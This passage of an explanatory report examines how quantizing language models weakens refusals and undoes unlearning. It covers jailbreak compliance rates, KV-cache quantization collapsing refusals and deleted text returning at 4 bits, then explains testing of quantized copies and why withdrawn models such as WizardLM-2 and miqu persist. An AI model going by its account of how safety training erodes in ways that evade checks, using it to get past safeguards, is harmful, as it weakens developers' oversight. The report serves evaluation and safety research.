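| 2 bits (QuIP#) | 78.8% | 13.5% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| 16 bits, refusals deliberately removed | 58.7% | 37.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

The 2-bit copy produced much more gibberish, but that does not explain the whole change. Among the answers the linguists could classify as safe or unsafe, the unsafe share rose from 7.5% to 14.6%. The 4-bit copy was about as safe as the original. QUIK was the safest of the three 4-bit methods for Llama but the least safe for Mistral 7B.

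Safety tests in English can miss losses in other languages. Al Hakim and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ left Qwen2.5-7B's share of safe answers in English at 87%, but lowered it from 81% to 74% in Korean and from 81% to 72% in Arabic. The study counted nonsense separately, so some of the lost safe answers may have become nonsense rather than harmful advice.

Kaya tested more directly whether general damage causes the changes, using three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On 400 prompts designed to get around refusals, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction on a different test. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the model's rate of harmful continuations rose from 18.0%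 to 24.2%. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change on either test.

Kaya then made copies of Llama and Qwen2.5 with random errors as large as the real rounding errors. On average, these copies behaved almost like the originals. Reversing the sign of every real error moved both models' results in the opposite direction, though neither reversal was significant on its own. Halving the errors in Llama barely changed how well it predicted text, but the model still complied 5.8 points less often than the original. The exact pattern of errors therefore seems to matter more than their size, and a perplexity test could miss the effect.

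Q4_K_M caused no significant change in either model, which is consistent with Kadadekar's result. Both studies tested only small models, so they don't show how larger ones behave.

Quantization flips safety labels in both directions, as it does benchmark answers. In Kaya's study, 3–10% of answers changed label in 8-bit copies, but the rate of harmful answers did not change significantly. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that 6–21% of previously unbiased answers became biased at 3 bits. That figure alone does not establish a rise in bias, because other answers may have changed from biased to unbiased.

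### Deleted text that returned at 4 bits

A developer may want to delete private details, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Retraining without the material is expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning, a short round of extra training that makes the model less likely to produce that material. Most methods also train the model to keep its other abilities.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six unlearning methods on models fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The table shows how closely a model's continuations matched the novels, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. GA_KLR trains the model to make the text less likely, while NPO_GDR treats the text as an example of a bad answer.

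| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After GA_KLR | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| After NPO_GDR | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

For the four removal methods that also protect other abilities, Zhang and colleagues report that models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Weighting the two memory scores in their main table equally gives similar averages of 23% and 86%. But the 4-bit figure seems to be relative to a 4-bit copy of the original model, which also retains less of that knowledge. Relative to the full-precision original, the 4-bit average is about 62%, which is still far above the full-precision average.

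The model fine-tuned without the novels did not reproduce them any better at 4 bits. Quantization can undo an attempt to suppress knowledge, but it can't supply text the model never learned.

### Why the unlearning disappeared

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning changes the weights by less than the rounding step. If the largest weight is 200, their 4-bit format has a step of 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. A weight that moves from 3 to 5 during unlearning is therefore zero in the 4-bit copies of both the original and the unlearned model. At 8 bits the step is about 1.6, so 3 and 5 round to different values.

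This can't be the whole explanation, because small changes spread over many weights normally survive rounding on average. Suppose unlearning raises 1,000 weights by a tenth of a step each. About 100 of them will be close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it, and each of those will move by a full step, so the total change will be about the same as before rounding.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, trace much of this fragility to the training code. Several popular unlearning programs store the weights in BF16 and round them after every training step. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00001 is rounded away. Near 0.001, they are less than 0.00001 apart, so the same update has an effect. As a result, 83–95% of the weights never changed, and those that did were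 mostly close to zero. A coarse 4-bit format rounds many of these small weights to zero both before and after unlearning.

To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the program rounded the stored weights, making it round up or down at random with probabilities that preserved small updates on average. They stopped training before the models had forgotten too much, then quantized them to a 4-bit format called FP4. After quantization, the score for reproducing news articles rose by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 points with random rounding. Random rounding also changed the weights more overall, which probably accounts for part of the benefit.

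How much removed text comes back also depends on the quantization format. In Yuan and Yuan's tests, GPTQ and AWQ brought back almost nothing when each block of 128 weights shared a scale, but GPTQ brought back much more when a whole row shared one. Zhang and colleagues had found strong recovery with both methods but did not state the block size. llama.cpp uses blocks smaller than 128 weights, so GGUF files may be less affected, but small blocks don't guarantee this, since FP4 brought text back even with blocks of 64.

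### Attempts at a remedy

Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, which makes larger changes but only to the parts of the network most involved in producing the unwanted text. With SURE, the 4-bit GA_KLR model's score on the novels fell from 75.6 to 16.4, but its score on related material it was meant to retain also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

Later work looks for changes that survive rounding with less damage. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights and concentrate the unlearning in a small set of added weights. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes changing only selected layers. The method in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that can change slightly without affecting what the model has forgotten.

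Some newer unlearning methods remain effective at 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports scores of 5.8 for reproducing the news articles and 0.9 for the novels, lower than the 20.1 and 14.0 for models trained without those texts. *KUDA* (2026) tests a method on hazardous knowledge as well as news and books, and reports that the unlearning held at 4 bits, with some loss of general ability.

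*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) reports less encouraging results. None of the seven unlearning methods it tested on Llama 3 8B combined thorough forgetting, good general ability and resistance to 4-bit quantization. The studies used different methods and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The failure in 2024 was not inevitable, but a developer would have to test a quantized copy to know whether unlearning survives.

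### What testing the copies would involve

A model can pass tests at full precision and behave differently once quantized, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows. Testers therefore need to examine the files people download. A result for "4-bit" copies in general is not enough, because Kaya found that neither bits per weight nor the loss in text prediction showed which copies would behave differently.

The first step is to check that the file works at all. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of published GGUF files, warns that publishers can release unusable 2-bit files without noticing. It recommends catching such failures with either a quick test on 100 common words or a perplexity measurement. A file that passes still needs separate safety tests.

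Testers should give the original model and the quantized copy the same prompts, with the same chat template and settings. The prompts should be in several languages and include harmless requests that look harmful, so that a copy that refuses everything doesn't appear safer. Testers should count changes from refusal to compliance and from compliance to refusal, and record nonsense answers separately. If 10% of the answers change category, a test with 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the original was trained to forget something, testers should also repeat the memory tests on the quantized copy.

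People need to check some of the automated labels. In Kaya's study, the AI judge labeled 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to the prompts with a compliant opening as harmful, while Kaya labeled 38% as harmful. Many answers had reached the length limit just as the model began to comply. Searching for typical refusal phrases can be even less reliable. For a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B, Kadadekar's phrase search and AI judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart.

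The user's settings can also affect refusals. Some programs can quantize the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results during a conversation, while leaving the weights at 16 bits. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B refused 73% of harmful requests with a 16-bit cache, 72% with a 3-bit cache and 13% with a 2-bit cache. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's refusal rate already dropped from 52% to 33% at 3 bits.

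Testing quantized copies of a small model takes a modest amount of computing time. Generating 1,000 answers of 300 tokens with each of Unsloth's 25 GGUF versions of Qwen3 8B would take about 29 hours at 72 tokens per second, the speed of a Q4_K_M copy of Llama 3.1 8B on an M2 Ultra. A developer that gives quantizers early access could test their files before launch, but would have to repeat the tests whenever they replaced a file.

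## How many copies exist and what withdrawal of the original leaves

A developer that finds a serious fault in a released model can delete the model's page in minutes, but this does not affect copies that other people hold. How much the deletion achieves depends on how many copies exist, who has them and what could make them disappear.

### Repositories and files

Hugging Face had 176,000 public GGUF repositories in May 2026, according to *Local AI is having its moment!* by its chief executive (Delangue, 2026). People added about 5,100 a month from October to February and 9,700 in April. Delangue suggests that new models and better tools caused the increase. At the April rate, the total would have passed 240,000 by December.

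GGUF repositories make up roughly 6% of the public models on Hugging Face. *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), a digest of Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), reports 2.96 million public models in total. It also reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. Qwen made 54 of these, and others made the remaining 99.8%. Any single release has far fewer copies, because the conversions cover many Qwen models and some are of fine-tuned versions.

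A repository can hold one file or dozens. Unsloth's 25 GGUF versions of Qwen3-8B are the same model at different levels of rounding, and publishers may split one version of a large model into several files. There seems to be no public count of GGUF files across the whole site, and such a count would mostly measure how many sizes publishers offer.

### Downloads and machines

*Models Download Stats* explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files rather than completed downloads. These include requests that only ask for details about a file without transferring it, so a program that checks for a newer version can add to the total. For most kinds of model, only a small settings file counts, but for GGUF every file does. Someone who fetches all 25 versions of Qwen3-8B adds 25 downloads, although Hugging Face believes most people fetch just one file.

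Hugging Face also counts repeat downloads by the same person, according to its *Hub documentation*, so the 5.1 million downloads of Unsloth's Qwen3.8 files in five days could come from far fewer people. In a 2026 forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users reported all-time totals that fell from one day to the next.

Download counts can also understate the number of copies. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that a company may download a model once and then run it from its own storage, and that cloud services keep their own copies. Other sites, such as ModelScope, also distribute models. Deletions have the opposite effect, because a download count doesn't fall when somebody deletes the file.

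The closest thing to a count of machines comes from SentinelLABS's security study *Silent Brothers*. SentinelLABS and the company Censys scanned the internet for 293 days for computers running Ollama, a popular program for GGUF files, and found 175,108 in 130 countries. About 48% of them, or 84,000, had a model in Q4_K_M.

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The scan could find only machines whose owners had changed this setting, so it missed most private users, as well as everyone who runs models in other programs. It may also have counted some machines more than once, because home internet addresses can change. More than a third of the machines appeared only once. About 23,000 machines (13%) appeared more than 100 times, and this is a safer minimum for the number of computers that keep models for months.

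### Copies that counts of derivatives leave out

Researchers who map families of models often ignore quantized copies. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 major open models and the models others derive from them, but they leave out GGUF and MLX versions, which would inflate their figures for fine-tuning. This exclusion is reasonable because they want to know whose models developers build on. By their measure, 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 came from Qwen models.

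Lambert and Brand's exclusion of GGUF and MLX copies would be a mistake in a study of what survives withdrawal, because a GGUF copy is a working version of the original, while a fine-tuned model may behave quite differently. The omission can be large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, of which 5 were fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Lambert and Brand's rule would remove any of those 13 that were in GGUF or MLX format.

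Lambert and Brand's download figures cover the same list of major models, so they probably miss most downloads from quantizers' pages too. A model could then appear to be losing users when people had only switched to smaller copies.

### When copies are independent

Two copies are independent with respect to a cause of loss if that cause can destroy one and leave the other. For example, a publisher that closes its Hugging Face account removes its own copy of a model but leaves another publisher's copy, while a court order requiring Hugging Face to remove the model would affect both.

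Suppose there are *n* copies. A shared cause destroys all of them with probability *c*, and otherwise each disappears for reasons of its own with probability *q*. Then

chance of losing every copy = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

More copies shrink only the second term. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a host has a 5% chance of removing a model entirely over some period, and that each uploader has a 10% chance of deleting their own copy. For each private disk, suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner deletes the file or the disk fails, and assume for now that nothing affects all the disks at once.

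| Copies | Chance of losing all, on one host | Chance of losing all, on private disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 0.0001% |

Beyond the first few, extra repositories on one host add almost no protection, whereas copies on 20 unreliable private disks are very unlikely to all be lost if the disks fail independently. In practice, private disks share some risks too. For example, many owners might delete an old model when a better one comes out. If that adds a 1% chance of losing every disk copy, the risk of losing all 20 can't fall below 1%, but it is still lower than with any number of repositories on the one host.

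Hugging Face hosts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models, so all of them depend on one company's decisions. They may not all be stored as separate files. Localbench found that different publishers' Q8_0 copies can be identical, and a host can save space by storing identical data once and linking several repositories to it.

Private copies make a popular model much more likely than an obscure one to survive the removal of its GGUF repository. If only one in 10,000 of Unsloth's 5.1 million downloads left a lasting copy on somebody's disk, there would be 510 private copies. At the same rate, a model with 121 downloads, the most that any of the 22 Featherless copies had, would probably have none.

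### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM-2. Its largest version was a 141-billion-parameter fine-tune of Mixtral 8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral. Microsoft deleted it within hours. In a post that Android Authority reproduced, the team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which was required before release. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), which relayed a report by The Information, Microsoft required an internal safety board to approve every model before publication.

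Microsoft withdrew the model after a few hours. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded it by then and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, and concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment.

In July 2026, more than two years after the withdrawal, a full-precision copy was still on Hugging Face. That copy, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, had 9,808 downloads in the previous month. A quantized copy, MaziyarPanahi's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF*, had 65,887 monthly downloads in January 2025, nine months after the withdrawal. The number of complete copies downloaded was probably lower, because the publisher split the files. The Q2_K version has five parts, so if every download were one of those parts, they would make about 13,000 complete copies.

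Companies also kept the model available. OctoAI, a hosting firm, had started offering it just before Microsoft deleted it. Instead of removing it, OctoAI asked Vijil, which tests AI systems, to test it for toxicity. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports an average pass rate of 98.3% over nine categories, compared with 89.5% for Mixtral 8x22B. It also reports an average of 92.9% for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, but that model's nine results in the table average 98.5%, so WizardLM-2 did about as well as that model. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, and Microsoft's own test may have covered other things, but the result suggests that Microsoft withdrew the model because of a missed procedure rather than because it was dangerous.

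The case is weaker evidence about withdrawal than it first appears, because the copies were labelled Apache 2.0, a licence that allows redistribution, and there is no sign that Microsoft tried to have them taken down. It shows how quickly copies spread and how long they last when nobody tries to remove them.

### The miqu leak

The miqu leak is a more extreme case because the public never had the original. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that around 28 January 2024, an account called Miqu Dev uploaded an unknown 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, and somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan the same day. Users soon suspected that the model came from Mistral. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time, in early tests.

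Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had built the model by further training Meta's Llama 2. Mensch did not ask for the leaked copy to be removed and only commented on the page that the uploader "might consider attribution". The files were still there in April 2025.

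The miqudev repository *miqu-1-70b* contained three versions of the model. Each bits-per-weight figure below is the file size in bits divided by 69 billion weights.

| File | Size | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 25.5 GB | 3.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 41.4 GB | 4.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 48.8 GB | 5.7 |

These files were enough to run the model. But most software for fine-tuning or merging models (combining their weights without further training) was designed for 16-bit weights in the format used by Hugging Face's Transformers library, and only Mistral had those.

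### What dequantization restores

Within about two days, volunteers had expanded the largest of the three files to 16 bits. The best-known result is 152334H's *miqu-1-70b-sf*. Dequantizing a file takes three steps:

1. The program calculates each weight from its stored code, as it would to run the model.
2. It renames the tensors and reverses the changes in row order that the original conversion to GGUF had made.
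3. It saves each number in 16 bits.

The second step is easy to get wrong. 152334H said that an earlier attempt by alpindale, who later re-uploaded WizardLM-2, had its tensors more wrongly arranged. Hugging Face's documented Transformers option for expanding GGUF files has since made this work routine.

Dequantization restores a model's earlier format but cannot recover the detail lost in quantization. In the earlier example of a Q4_0 block, a weight of 0.12 became 0.10, and it is still 0.10 after dequantization, though now stored in 16 bits. The miqu file grew from 48.8 GB to about 138 GB without gaining any information. Its weights still had only 5-bit precision, although a machine-learning scientist quoted by VentureBeat called the result "a good unquantized version".

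152334H ran both files on the same prompt. Their outputs matched for the first 22 words and then diverged. The weights were almost identical, so the divergence probably came from small differences in how the two programs do arithmetic. In 152334H's own tests, the expanded model scored 74.0% on MMLU and 70.4% on GSM8K. Nobody outside Mistral can work out how much of the original's ability the expanded model retains, because that requires a comparison with the original.

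The lost detail matters less if the model will be quantized again. If the errors from two rounds of quantization are independent, their average squares add up, and each extra bit cuts the average squared error to about a quarter. A 4-bit copy made from a 5-bit file then has 1 + ¼ = 1.25 times the average squared error of a 4-bit copy made from the original. Its typical error is about 12% larger, compared with about 3% for a 3-bit copy. Anyone who wanted a small version of miqu therefore gave up little accuracy by starting from the leaked file. For instance, dranger003 published a new set of GGUF files based on 152334H's version, with an importance matrix calculated from Wikipedia text.

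152334H's page lists 25 fine-tuned models, 50 merges, 13 adapters (small sets of added weights) and 14 quantized versions that other people built from the model. 152334H had added a licence that forbade merging without permission, but had no rights in the model and so was in a poor position to restrict it. Some of the 50 merges may have had permission or come before the licence, but the licence clearly did little to discourage merging.

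One of the merges began as Mistral's 16-bit original, which was quantized to a 5-bit GGUF file. 152334H expanded that file to 16 bits, and somebody then interleaved the model's 80 layers with copies of themselves to make a 120-layer model with 103 billion parameters. Others quantized the result for *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, which was still online in August 2026. Deleting the three leaked files would not affect any of the later models.

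### Tracing a copy to its source

A developer or host that wants to remove every copy of a model first has to find them. The usual way to recognise a known file is by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, but changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different hash. Quantization changes nearly every byte, so the hash of a Q4_K_M file has no visible relation to the hash of the original.

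The hash also differs between Q4_K_M files of the same model if their publishers used different calibration text. Even editing the model's name in the metadata changes the file's hash. A list of hashes can therefore block uploads of exact duplicates, but it would need a separate entry for each of Unsloth's 25 versions of Qwen3-8B and for each version from every other publisher.

Hugging Face also has base-model tags, which uploaders use to name the model a copy comes from. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to draw family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. The tags work reasonably well when uploaders are honest, and they can identify copies that share no data with the original. But nothing forces an uploader to add a tag or get it right. MaziyarPanahi had to correct the base model on the GGUF copy of WizardLM-2 after publishing it. Longpre and colleagues had annotators record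 each model's origin because the site's own data often lacked it.

A tag may also point to an intermediate copy instead of the original model. Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, behind Qwen and Google. Unsloth mostly republishes other developers' models, so anyone tracing a withdrawn model's descendants would also have to follow the tags through Unsloth's copies.

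Comparing the weights is more reliable. Quantization moves each weight only a little, so the copy's weights still rise and fall with the original's. Even plain rounding to 2 bits, with an average squared error equal to 25% of the weights' variance, leaves a correlation of about

1 ÷ √1.25 ≈ 0.89

if the errors are independent of the weights. For unrelated models, the correlation should be close to zero. In a tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, chance alone would typically produce about 0.0002. One tensor is therefore enough to recognise an ordinary quantized copy.

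The comparison could also require little downloading, because a program can fetch a single tensor from a GGUF file. At 4.5 bits per weight, a tensor of that size takes up 9.4 MB. Fetching one from each of 176,000 repositories would mean downloading about 1.7 TB, which is less than the size of Unsloth's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B repository alone.

The weights can show which model came first. In a dequantized file, the weights in each block still take only the few values that the codes allowed, a pattern that a full-precision original would not have. Further training blurs this pattern. Laufer and colleagues cite research that infers which fine-tuned models descend from which by the size of their weights, which tend to be larger in models nearer the top of a family tree.

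Someone can make a copy harder to identify by reordering the network's internal units, so that it gives the same answers but its tensors no longer line up with the original's. The person searching also needs the original weights, which in miqu's case only Mistral had. None of these methods can find a file on a private disk.

A watermark can help a developer trace a leaked model but not recover it. If the developer gives each early-access partner a slightly different version of the weights, it can trace a leaked file to the partner who had that version. Mensch did not explain how miqu's watermark worked or whether Mistral used it to trace the leak.

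### What a takedown can still achieve

Neither Microsoft nor Mistral seems to have pursued the copies, so their cases do not show that a determined effort would fail. Hosts do remove models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face deleted several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing, including one deleted by a co-founder. It left up similar models of Joe Biden, which suggests that removals may be inconsistent. These were voice models rather than language models, but Hugging Face has the same control over GGUF repositories.

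Removing a few pages could have a large effect, because people mostly use the copies that are easiest to find. According to *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026*, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads on Hugging Face. Among the GGUF copies of WizardLM-2, MaziyarPanahi's had 65,887 downloads in a month, while XelotX's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF*, which had almost the same description, had 48, though the two counts were recorded on different dates. If the popular page had disappeared, some users would have looked for another copy, but many would probably have chosen a different model.

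Programs such as LM Studio could also stop offering a model to their users. LM Studio's own account had 16.4% of downloads of new models in Longpre and colleagues' study. If a few companies cooperated, a developer could make a withdrawn model much harder for a casual user to get.

Withdrawing the original does not remove the copies people already have. SentinelLABS found that about 32% of the exposed Ollama machines were in the data centres of large cloud companies, which can shut down a customer's server. Another 32% were on home and telecom networks, where no company has that power. The researchers could not identify the network type for up to a fifth of the machines, depending on the classification method. They conclude that no central authority could switch off the whole group.

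A takedown would also have to be very fast. WizardLM-2 was online for a few hours, but GGUF copies of Qwen4-35B-A3B came out at the same time as the model's announcement. If the developer had decided to withdraw the model an hour later, it would have had to contact several organisations as well as everyone who had downloaded a copy.

Surviving copies lose value over time. When miqu leaked, VentureBeat described it as approaching GPT-4, then the best model available. Later that year, Meta released Llama 3.1 8B. In Kurt's tests, its 4.9 GB Q4_K_M copy scored 77.4% on GSM8K, compared with the 70.4% that 152334H measured for a version of miqu whose source file was ten times the size. The test settings may have differed, and miqu was still well ahead on MMLU, with 74.0% against 62.4%. But for many purposes, users soon had little reason to prefer the leaked model. By June 2026, Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf*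 (2024) marked the expanded version as "Cold", which presumably means that the company no longer kept it loaded.

This decline helps most when the developer is worried that a poor or untested model will become widely used, and less when the model contains private data or knowledge that could help somebody cause serious harm. Leaked personal details are still private after better models appear, and if newer models refuse a dangerous request, a person who wants an answer has a reason to keep the old file.
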